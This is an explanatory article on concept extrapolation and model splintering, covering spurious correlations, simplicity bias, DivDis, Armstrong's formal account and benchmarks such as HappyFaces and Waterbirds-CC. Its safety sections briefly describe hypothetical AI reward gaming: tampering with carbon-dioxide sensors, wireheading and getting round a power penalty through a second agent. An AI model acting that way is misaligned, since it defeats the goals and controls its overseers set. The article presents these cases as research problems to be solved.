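# Concept extrapolation: learning several rules that fit the training data and asking humans to choose between them

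## When the training data fit more than one rule

Concept extrapolation is the problem of carrying a concept, feature or goal safely from the situations in which an AI system learned it to new ones. The problem arises because machine-learning systems learn concepts from examples, and a set of examples usually fits more than one concept. Which concept the system learned makes no difference while new cases resemble the examples. In an unfamiliar case, the concepts can give different answers (a breakdown some researchers call model splintering), and the examples provide no reason to prefer one answer. One approach is to train several models that all fit the examples but disagree about new cases, then use a few human answers to choose among them.

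*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) gives an example. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could learn to label photographs by the animal. It could also learn to label them by the background, with grass meaning "cow" and sand meaning "camel". Both rules label every training photograph correctly, but they disagree on a photograph of a cow in the desert, which the animal rule labels "cow" and the background rule labels "camel".

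The labelled photographs are the training data, which many papers call source data. The target data are inputs from the new situation, usually without labels. Here they might be photographs of a mix of cows and camels on all sorts of ground. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every input, and it is training-consistent if it fits the training data. The animal rule is the intended concept, the one the designers meant, and the background rule is a rival concept.

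The same problem occurs in medical data. Lee and colleagues describe a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

Underspecification is the general condition in which the training data do not single out one rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a whole training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that engineers set aside for testing. This matters because held-out accuracy is the usual evidence that a model works. Held-out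 photographs from the cow and camel collection also show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the background rule scores 100% on them.

### Complete and incomplete spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. It is complete when the rival concept agrees with the intended one on every training example, but not on all target data. If the photographer had included even a few cows on sand, the correlation would be incomplete, because the background would still predict most of the training labels but would get those examples wrong.

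Much of the research on shortcuts concerns the incomplete kind. For instance, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies what it describes as one of the most canonical cases, in which the intended features predict the label perfectly and the spurious features predict it imperfectly. A training method can then exploit the examples where the two kinds of features conflict.

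When the correlation is complete, the training data contain no examples on which the rules disagree, and collecting more data of the same kind does not add any. Each new photograph of a cow on grass fits both rules, so it cannot eliminate either.

More data quickly removes ties that arise by accident. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates the chance that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, present in half of all cases, matches all *n* positive examples. This chance is 2^(1−*n*), which is a certainty with one example and 1 in 512 with ten. The tie between cows and grass comes from how the photographs were collected, so adding more photographs from the same place does not remove it.

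Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, supply a formula that makes the contrast exact. They treat a learner as an ideal data compressor, which picks the rule *p* with the lowest total cost:

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

Here *L*(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors add. Suppose the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule and makes no errors. If the background rule's errors add 0.1 bit per example, the animal rule needs fewer bits in total once *N* passes 10,000. If they add 0.01 bit, *N* has to pass 100,000. With a complete correlation, the background rule makes no errors on the training data either, so *D* is zero for both rules and the rule with the shorter description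 needs fewer bits in total at every *N*.

This last step is an inference from the formula, and real networks are not ideal compressors. But when Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, the dataset sizes at which trained networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976).

More varied data can help when more data of the same kind does not. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in a simplified statistical model with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. They proved that if the misleading cue relates to the label in the same way in every environment, no sample size is large enough to identify the stable features. The cue in their model is noisy, so it is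 not completely correlated with the label, but the obstacle is of the same kind. In their simulations, making the environments differ more from one another raised the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%. This remedy requires suitably varied data before deployment, such as photographs of cows in deserts, and the problem arises when engineers can't get such data.

### Simplicity bias

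Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits one model by minimising its error on the training data. When more than one rule fits the data, the model tends to learn the easiest one. This is called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined "easy" precisely. They built artificial datasets in which several coordinates of the input each predict the label perfectly, and counted a coordinate as simpler if it needs fewer straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. In the easiest coordinate, positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of zero, while in harder ones the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

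Networks that learned from all the coordinates together relied only on the easiest. Scrambling the others left the predictions unchanged, even in a dataset with 249 hard coordinates and a single easy one. When Shah and colleagues removed the easy coordinate, the same kind of network learned the hard ones and reached 100% accuracy. The networks relied on the easy coordinate even in another dataset where it could predict only 95% of the labels and each hard coordinate could predict them all.

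The reliability of the shortcut does matter in some models of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which every example carries the features at the same strength. At the start of training, the network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature exactly when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s is the strength of the shortcut, β_c is the strength of the intended feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. If the shortcut matches the label in three quarters of the examples, it has to be more than twice as strong as the intended feature to be learned faster. If it matches in every example (α = 1), it only has to be stronger.

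LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, went further and proved what happens over long training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. In their setting, each input is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a pattern known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The shortcut is easier because it requires only one number, whereas neither of the first two numbers alone carries any information about the label.

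Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pattern both grow geometrically, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of roughly √*d* and soon dominates. From then on, the network labels nearly all the training examples correctly, with growing confidence. Confident correct answers produce very little of the error signal that drives weight growth, so the XOR weights almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed training for as many steps as the network would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut. By that point, as *d* increases, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut holds and 0% on inputs where it fails.

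The theorem covers only a two-layer network on this artificial task. It also requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, which is close to the complete case. For a constant share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only simulations and an idealised analysis of a single neuron. In that setting the network can eventually learn XOR, but in the simulations it also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

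Which rule is easiest to learn also depends on the training procedure. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which the position of one bright pixel also identified the digit, so the pixel and the digit were completely correlated. The network trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns strong and weak features at the same rate, relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the order reversed, and Muon did better at recognising digits without it. Changing the optimiser can therefore change which rule a network learns, but it is not a reliable way to get the intended one.

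### Why training again from another random start is not enough

Training several models may not produce different rules. In an ordinary ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and combine the outputs. If one rule is much easier to learn than the rest, the networks all tend to learn it, because they share the data and the training procedure that made it easy. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem holds with probability close to 1 over the random starting weights, so in their setting any additional network would almost certainly learn the same shortcut.

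In experiments, Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied exclusively on the simplest feature in their datasets. Lee and colleagues trained a two-member ensemble to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On the combination of bird and background where the ensemble did worst, its accuracy was 34.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

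*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which search methods that did not use gradients still favored simple solutions. The proposed explanation, called the "volume hypothesis", is that simple solutions take up orders of magnitude more of the space of possible networks than complex ones. If that is right, a random start will usually lead to a simple rule whatever the search method.

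Random starts can still be useful. D'Amour and colleagues found that pipelines identical except for the random seed can produce models with different shortcuts. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that randomly started ensembles were surprisingly hard to beat on larger tasks, and that in language modelling none of the several methods tested for increasing diversity did better. These comparisons measured general performance on new data, not whether the ensembles found a harder rule that was completely correlated with an easier one in training. Random starts plausibly give variety among rules of similar difficulty, but very little when one rule is far easier than the others.

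### The set of training-consistent hypotheses

If the training data cannot choose between the rules, it makes sense to look at all the rules that fit. Lee and colleagues define this set formally. Let *F* be the class of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) the expected error of model *f* on data like the training data, and ε a small tolerance. The set is then

*F*_ε = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }

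The rules that fit the training data give nearly identical answers on anything that resembles it, so a held-out test cannot distinguish them. Lee and colleagues conclude that one should spread belief over as much of this set of rules as possible instead of relying on a single rule. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) expresses a similar idea, that a set of hypotheses should agree on what is known and interpret what is unknown in different ways.

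The full set of rules that fit the training data is far too large to search, and many of them differ only on images that will never come up. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two rules as the same if they give the same labels to everything in the target data. Even then, twenty ambiguous photographs with two possible labels each allow up to 2^20 labellings, more than a million, if the models are flexible enough to produce them all. Few of these would match a concept that a person would recognise.

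This approach also assumes, as Pagliardini and colleagues state, that some rule is optimal both on the training data and in the new situation, which can be false. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show. If so, a rule that uses only the lesion's appearance fits the training data less well than one that also uses the ink, and choosing among the best-fitting rules would not recover the intended one.

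Where the assumption holds, Lee and colleagues' method DivDis has two steps, diversify and disambiguate. In the diversify step, engineers train several hypotheses to fit the training data but give different answers on the unlabelled target data. With cows and camels, the target photographs would include some cows on sand, and training the hypotheses to disagree about those can lead one to rely on the animal and another on the background. In the disambiguate step, engineers use extra information to choose one of the hypotheses, and the label of a single photograph of a cow on sand may be enough.

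All this requires some target examples that the intended and rival concepts label differently. Their share of the target data is the disagreement rate. If it is zero, the target photographs can't help separate the hypotheses into animal and background, and a person's label for any photograph wouldn't show which hypothesis is intended.

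## Model splintering: how a concept breaks down when the model of the world changes

The rules for cows and camels stop agreeing when unusual photographs arrive. A concept can also break down when technology changes, or when people learn to describe the world in more detail. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and it happened along with the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medicine then advanced until a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally define death by the state of the brain, and that definition would have to change too if someone learned to reconstruct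 brains.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, named this kind of breakdown model splintering in 2020. Armstrong sees most everyday concepts as labels for bundles of features that usually occur together, and a label works for as long as they do. Honour, for example, has already splintered. The word has covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and much else, yet most people in an honour culture would have felt that it meant one definite thing. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, the instruction would have become ambiguous as those features separated. Armstrong expects happiness to splinter in the same way.

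Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who are both co-authors of *Concept Extrapolation*, later separated four terms:

- Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts when one model of the world replaces another.
- Value splintering is what happens to a goal, preference or reward function when the concepts it depends on splinter. (A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and the AI tries to make the score as high as possible.)
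- Concept extrapolation is carrying a feature or concept from one model of the world to another. Franklin and colleagues add that it should preserve as much of the meaning as possible.
- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, preference, reward function or goal.

Suppose engineers want an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and reward it for low readings from a network of sensors. While the AI can't touch the sensors, low readings mean low concentrations. Once it can tamper with them, it can lower the readings without removing any carbon dioxide. This breakdown in the link between readings and concentrations is model splintering, and it is also value splintering because the reward depends on the readings. Successful value extrapolation would give the AI a reward that still favours reducing carbon dioxide.

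### The formal account

Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, describes a model of the world as a set of three things:

*M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}

*F* is the set of features the model uses. *E* is the set of environments the model covers, where an environment is a possible combination of feature values. *Q* is a probability distribution that gives the chance of some facts given others. In a simple model of a gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance. The environments are those in which the ideal gas law roughly holds, and *Q* contains that law, so three of the features predict the fourth.

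A refinement *M*\* covers everything that *M* covers and predicts at least as well. The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume of the molecules themselves, which differs from gas to gas. One environment in the old model (a litre of gas at a certain temperature and pressure) becomes several in the new one (a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on). A map *q* takes each new environment back to the old one it came from, in this case by dropping the molecular volume.

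Now suppose that the AI has a reward function *R* defined on the old features. It needs a new one, *R*\*, defined on the new features, and the two should agree wherever the old model applied:

*R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*)) for every *e*\* in *E*\*₀

Here *E*\*₀ is the set of new environments that have a counterpart in the old model. Armstrong calls any *R*\* that satisfies the equation a refactoring of *R*. The equation places no limit on *R*\* outside *E*\*₀, so there are usually many refactorings, most of them bizarre. Armstrong therefore considers only the "natural" ones, which are simple to state. The reward splinters if it has no single natural refactoring in the new model, typically because several exist and give different rewards.

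In Daniel Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that this formalism can represent any change of model, but that it might be useful only as a tool for thinking. Toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds are about as easy to build as ones in which it fails, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which kind the real world resembles.

### An example with rubes and bleggs

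Armstrong borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. A supervisor trains an AI to recognise rubes but pays attention only to colour, giving a reward of 1 for each red object the AI counts and 0 for each blue one.

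The AI's sensors also record texture, shape and glow, so its model is a refinement of the supervisor's. Write each feature as 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. A rube is then red = 1, smooth = 1, cube = 1 and dark = 1, and a blegg has 0 for all four. Any reward of the form

α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

gives 1 for every rube and 0 for every blegg, and so matches the supervisor's reward exactly. The weight on red can even be negative. The new features have not yet splintered the reward, though, because all these formulas agree on every object that the AI expects to meet.

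Then a red, furry egg arrives that doesn't glow and has vanadium inside. Armstrong uses this object to illustrate splintering. The formulas score it as follows:

| Reward | Rube | Blegg | Red, furry, dark egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cube | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| equal mix of all four | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cube + 0.5 · smooth + 0.5 · dark − red | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

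Each row is a training-consistent hypothesis, and the egg is a piece of target data on which the hypotheses disagree.

The formula in the last row has the colour backwards, but even that may do no harm for a long time. Suppose the AI sees an object from so far away that it can make out only its colour, red. Its distribution *Q* was formed on ordinary rubes, so it infers that the object is also smooth, dark and a cube, and the formula gives 1, which is correct. The error shows up only when an object has some of these features without the others.

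The definition needs the word "natural" because without a preference for simple rules, every new object would splinter every reward. If the next object is an ordinary rube, for example, "count all red objects" and "count all red objects except this one" both fit the training data. But the preference can also exclude a rule that people want. If the factory keeps one rube in a glass case to show to visitors, the correct instruction is to sort all the rubes except that one.

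Even among natural rules, a single odd egg among a trillion ordinary objects is enough for the reward to splinter, so Armstrong suggests measuring splintering by degree. One proposed measure gives each candidate reward *r* a weight *f*(*r*), which is higher the simpler *r* is and the better it fits the training rewards. Let *m*(*r*) be the highest expected score the AI could get by pursuing *r* alone. The measure is then

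Σ *f*(*r*) · *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) · *r*)

The first term is the weighted total if the AI could pursue each candidate separately, and the second is the best it can do with one course of action for all of them. Suppose two candidates have a weight of one half each, and the AI has to put the egg in one of two bins. If one candidate gives 1 for the rube bin and the other gives 1 for the blegg bin, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. For an ordinary rube, both candidates score the same bin higher, and the measure is zero. The measure is therefore above zero only when the candidates' disagreement affects what the AI should do.

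The order in which the AI learns things also matters. If it moves into the wider world while it can still detect only colour, the natural extension of its reward is to count red objects there. When it later learns to detect shape, the natural extension of that reward is still to count red objects, so it finds no ambiguity. If it had compared its latest model with the training data, it would have found that the supervisor might have meant either red objects or cubes. Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splintering by comparing its model with the training data every time the model changes, rather than with the previous model.

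This check can also detect ambiguity involving features that nobody recorded at first. Suppose the AI learns, after training, that objects contain metals. All the rubes in training contained palladium, but many in the wider world contain vanadium. The AI can reexamine the training data with the new feature included and discover that "contains palladium" was a possible meaning of "rube".

### The claim that most safety methods face this problem

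Armstrong argues that most problems in AI safety are cases of splintering. Armstrong's slides list wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, so the signal no longer tracks the desired behaviour. They also list Goodhart problems, in which a measure stops tracking the goal once an AI optimises for the measure. Franklin and colleagues add goal misgeneralisation, using the platform game CoinRun as their example. Agents trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to run to the right, and they tended to ignore the coin when it was elsewhere.

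The claim also applies to methods that don't involve learning human values. Attainable utility preservation, for instance, is meant to stop an AI from gaining too much power. It penalises an action according to how much the action changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This is a reasonable measure of power in ordinary situations, but Armstrong constructed a situation in which the AI could get round the penalty by using a second agent. There, the formula no longer matched the concept of power, and only an AI that could extrapolate the concept would have remained under control.

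The evidence for the general claim is a series of examples like these. Each fits the description, but problems that fit the same description need not have the same solution, and Armstrong has conceded that an idea that seems to apply everywhere deserves some suspicion. Filan asked whether work on simple images would teach anyone how to extrapolate a concept like legal equality. Armstrong replied that this was a practical question and that a good theory of extrapolation would already contain the answer.

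### Keeping every extrapolation that fits

Franklin and colleagues describe the goal of concept extrapolation and recommend retraining on new data during deployment. Armstrong proposed a more specific plan in Filan's interview. When an AI discovers that features it had treated as a single feature can occur separately, it should generate several possible meanings of its reward, then find a safe way to act on them or choose between them.

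Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The reward could mean "make people happy" or "make videos of happy people". The video version fits the training data perfectly, since the AI was only shown videos. Armstrong has a strong but unproven belief that an AI with a good model of the world would also easily find the version about people, because it is much simpler to connect the videos to real people than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Asking a person to choose between candidate rules depends on this, because the person can't select a rule that the AI never generates. Armstrong considers generating the right rule one of the bigger challenges, and harder than choosing it from the candidates.

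The target data determines which candidates are worth generating. Armstrong described a dataset in which each image contains two copies of the same handwritten digit, one above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use hundreds of features, since each curve of each zero is enough to distinguish that zero from a one. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they include digits whose left and right halves don't match, other candidates become relevant.

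Once the AI has several candidate rules, it can ask a person to choose between them. Armstrong called this a stopgap for current systems and said that it would ultimately not work. The AI can also combine the rules conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and each unit can either make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos. If the AI maximises the number of happy people plus the number of videos, it spends everything on videos. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms of those numbers, it spends 50 units on each, which gives 50 happy people and 50,000 videos. This is because each extra video adds less to the sum of logarithms than the one before, and having no happy people would make that sum minus infinity.

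Filan questioned Armstrong about cases in which the candidate extrapolations are opposites. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that they always will, and another is that they will want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Both fit everything the person has done so far, but once the blockchain passes that length, no outcome is good according to both. Averaging them then gives zero, as if the person had no preference.

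Armstrong agreed that conservative combination does not really work for strictly opposed values, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". Armstrong also argued that the AI should give such candidates little weight, because a sudden reversal makes a value more complicated, other human values don't behave that way, and people would say they don't want theirs to. These reasons are sensible, but they support trusting some candidates more than others before the AI combines any of them, so the safety of the mixture depends on how well that earlier filtering works.

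### Hidden concepts and indeterminate ones

Model splintering covers two problems. In the first, people have a definite concept in mind, but the training data don't show which one it is. In the second, the old concept doesn't determine how to classify the new cases. Armstrong draws the same distinction between preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail and preferences that are "fundamentally underdefined".

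The collapsed lung in the chest X-rays is an example of a hidden concept. A doctor asked about a patient without a drain can give the answer intended from the start. More human feedback solves this problem if the AI asks about the right cases.

In a very different future, it may be indeterminate whether a being is happy. The happy people we know have bodies, personalities and memories that connect one day to the next. Armstrong argues that there is no answer yet to whether a being without a continuous identity would count as happy, because our concept of happiness formed in a world where those features always came together. People will have to decide how to extend the concept. Some extensions are worse than others, and Armstrong thinks it clear that a statue of a happy person should not count as happy.

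The red, furry egg could be either kind of case. If the factory sorts its objects to extract palladium, the egg belongs with the bleggs, since it contains vanadium, and the intended concept was only hidden. If "rube" was only a convenient name for one of two piles, nothing anyone meant by it determines how to classify the egg. The formal definition doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because in both, several natural refactorings fit the old reward but classify the egg differently.

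The distinction changes what a human answer does. When the concept is hidden, the answer is evidence about something that was already true, and it can be mistaken. When the concept is indeterminate, the answer is a decision, and a different person might reasonably decide differently. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes splintering in terms that fit this second problem, as a move outside the real and imagined situations about which people have even vague preferences. (Its example is an AI chief executive that tries to maximise its company's share price.)

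### Whether a concept has only one extrapolation

In Filan's interview, Armstrong said that a concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. A repainted car is clearly still a car. Inertial mass had essentially one successor when physicists moved from Newton's theory to relativity. Temperature had at least two successors. Physicists now define it as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, while neuroscientists study how hot or cold something feels. Both ideas come from the ordinary observation that it is hot today.

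Armstrong argues that an extrapolation is easiest to find when the old concept was an approximation to something deeper. Newtonian mass approximates a quantity in relativity, so relativity shows how to extend it. Physics may therefore be a misleading guide to other concepts, and Armstrong added that physicists may have discarded other possible successors to their old concepts.

Values don't seem to have a deeper theory of this kind behind them. Armstrong denied that there is a "true essence of human value" for an AI to discover. Legal equality, for instance, developed out of many inconsistent feelings about fairness. If people started again from the same feelings, they might well arrive at a different principle that could also support a society. Armstrong still regards legal equality as a successful extrapolation. Another example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for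 women, which went well beyond what the declaration's authors intended but can be traced back to it fairly directly.

Armstrong thinks value extrapolation has no single correct answer for a method to converge on, so no theory guarantees that it will succeed, but a method also can't fail merely by missing an ideal answer. The aim is to reach any extrapolation that people would find adequate and could survive. The number of possible extrapolations keeps growing as the world changes, but Armstrong doesn't think the number of acceptable ones does. Armstrong considers the difficulty of reaching an acceptable one more a question for experiments than for theory.

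### The objection that this is only distribution shift

A sceptic could say that model splintering is an old problem with a new name. Machine-learning researchers already use the term "distribution shift" for when a system meets inputs unlike its training data, and they have proposed that a system should detect unfamiliar inputs and ask a supervisor what to do. Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues define it, is also close to the idea of many refactorings. Proponents of the concept of model splintering partly agree with the sceptic. Franklin and colleagues call it a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour, and Armstrong lists out-of-distribution behaviour as the current machine-learning version of the problem.

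One reply is that the two can have different causes. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may learn to go by colour. When a white cat appears, the inputs have changed but the classifier's features have not. In the example of the metals inside rubes, the AI's set of features grew. Engineers would monitor the inputs to prevent the first problem and control how the system revises its model to prevent the second. But this reply is fairly weak, because the remedies after the fact are much the same and Armstrong sees both as points on a continuum.

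An AI can predict well in a new situation and still have no usable goal there. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. If the evidence began to favour quantum physics over classical physics, AIXI would move probability from one group of programs to another, as it does after any observation. Its predictions would remain excellent, but nothing in that calculation would show when a goal stated in classical terms had stopped making sense. Armstrong's formalism compares the old model with the new one to find that point, which is when an AI should become cautious or ask for help.

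The strongest reply to the objection comes from the indeterminate cases. Robustness to distribution shift ordinarily means labelling new inputs correctly, which assumes that correct labels exist. If people have not yet settled whether a strange future being is happy, there is no correct label against which to measure a system's accuracy or robustness. The objection is mostly right about hidden concepts, because their intended labels do exist. Researchers can test a method on these concepts as they would any other method for distribution shift, by withholding the deciding labels during training and then scoring the method against them.

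## Benchmarks in which a wrong cue predicts every training label

In 2022 Aligned AI, a company whose researchers include Armstrong and Gorman, released HappyFaces, a test of this kind for image classifiers. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the training data, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A classifier can therefore fit all the labels using either the expression or the word, but these two rules give different labels to a smiling face with "SAD" written on it.

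Either rule could be the intended one. A classifier should go by the expression if it is meant to recognise emotions, but by the word if it is meant to extract text from images. A method has to produce both classifiers to do well on HappyFaces. A person could then choose between them by labelling one image that they classify differently. Aligned AI argues that this uses the person's time better than asking for a label whenever an image looks unfamiliar, because that one label shows which rule to apply to all the other images.

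HappyFaces is a simplified version of the task an AI agent faces when its goal has become ambiguous. The classifier trains once more on all the unlabelled images and needs to ask a human only once.

### How HappyFaces works

A method receives a labelled training set, in which the word always matches the expression, and an unlabelled set with all four combinations of word and expression. It gets no information about which combination an unlabelled image shows. A validation set contains equal numbers of the four combinations, and Aligned AI withheld a test set with a similar mix.

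The disagreement rate varies between versions of the unlabelled set. At 10%, the word and the expression conflict in 100 of every 1,000 images. Lower rates make the task harder because fewer images show that the two features can occur separately. Aligned AI eventually wants a method that needs only one such image.

Aligned AI set two measures of performance:

- The lowest disagreement rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the test images correctly.
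- The average performance across disagreement rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1.

A method can reach an average accuracy of 0.75 without separating the features. If both of its classifiers use only the word, then on a test set with equal numbers of the four combinations of word and expression, the one meant to detect words is always right and the one meant to detect expressions is right half the time. Two classifiers that label all the matching images correctly and the conflicting ones at random also average 0.75.

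Aligned AI's best posted results were an average of 0.903 across disagreement rates from 0% to 30%, and 0.925 at a rate of 10%, which is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. A perfect average is probably out of reach, because at rates close to zero the unlabelled images contain almost no evidence that the features can separate. Aligned AI compared two versions of its then-unpublished method with DivDis. One version was tuned for low disagreement rates, whereas DivDis tends to work best at around 50%, so the range favoured Aligned AI's method.

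One reader of Aligned AI's announcement thought the test resembled clustering more than extrapolation. The reader sketched a simple solution that first sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters. The labelled images identify two of these as "smiling with HAPPY" and "unsmiling with SAD". One classifier then labels the third cluster happy and the fourth sad, and another does the reverse. The reader did not expect this method to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels. But it would solve the task without any notion of a goal or of what the labels mean, so a good score on HappyFaces shows little more than that a method can separate two visible features.

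Success also depends on how hard the features are to see. A competition inspired by HappyFaces, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), used photographs of people, each with the word "old" or "young" written on it. The word matched the person's age in all 20,000 labelled photographs, but in only half of the roughly 70,000 unlabelled ones. The intended concept was age. Teams could test hypotheses by submitting several sets of answers to a leaderboard. DivDis, trained on part of the data, labelled 64% of the unlabelled photographs correctly, where going by the word alone would give 50%. It reached 97% on a practice dataset that replaced age with hair colour, which EffiSciences describes as much simpler to classify.

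### Making complete correlations from existing datasets

Another reader compared HappyFaces with Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds shown against land or water. The background usually matches the type of bird, but not always. The reader suggested removing the exceptions from the training data, which would give a test as hard as HappyFaces but more natural.

Lee and colleagues built this dataset and named it Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". They kept only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water in the training data. For the unlabelled target data they used the original validation set, which contains all four groups. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give figures from which the approximate share of each group follows:

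| Group | In the training data? | Share of target data | Label from the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Yes | 40% | Correct |
| Landbird on water | No | 40% | Wrong |
| Waterbird on water | Yes | 10% | Correct |
| Waterbird on land | No | 10% | Wrong |

The groups are so unequal in size that average accuracy can be misleading. A classifier that gets every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right has an average accuracy of 90%, even though it has not learned to recognise a waterbird without water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. This classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while random guessing gets about 50%. Lee and colleagues found that some existing methods, designed for incomplete correlations, did worse than guessing on datasets like this one.

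Lee and colleagues changed two other datasets in the same way. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise hair colour. In their version, CelebA-CC, the training data contain only blond women and dark-haired men, so gender predicts hair colour perfectly. The target data also include blond men and dark-haired women.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", which makes negation a misleading cue. Daniels and colleagues used a version of MultiNLI-CC with only two labels, "contradiction" and "not a contradiction". In its training data, every contradiction contains a negation word and no other pair does. The target data contain all four groups: contradictions and non-contradictions, each with and without negation words.

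CelebA-CC and the two-label MultiNLI-CC are even less balanced than Waterbirds-CC. When half of the target data are disagreements, dark-haired women make up 49% of the CelebA-CC images and blond men 1%. In MultiNLI-CC, contradictions without negation make up 47% and non-contradictions with negation 3%. A method that ignores the blond men gets a low worst-group accuracy, but this measure can be noisy for such a small group. A sample of 1,000 images with these proportions would include about 10 blond men, so misclassifying one of them would lower the group's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

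Worst-group accuracy also measures only how well the intended concept was learned. If one of two classifiers recognises birds perfectly, the score is 100% whether the other has learned the background or something meaningless. This is reasonable if engineers only want the right classifier. To find out whether a method had learned both concepts, Daniels and colleagues measured accuracy on both, as Aligned AI did with HappyFaces.

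#### Paired images

Researchers can control the correlation more precisely by joining two unrelated images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In the training data, a zero always appears with a car and a one always appears with a truck. The target data also contain zeros with trucks and ones with cars. The intended concept is the vehicle, but the digit is easier to learn.

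Pagliardini and colleagues made a similar dataset from digits and pictures of clothing, in which zeros appear with tops and ones with bottoms during training. If the four groups are the same size, as they can be in datasets like these, a classifier that relies only on the digit gets exactly half of the vehicles right, so average accuracy is more informative than it is for Waterbirds-CC.

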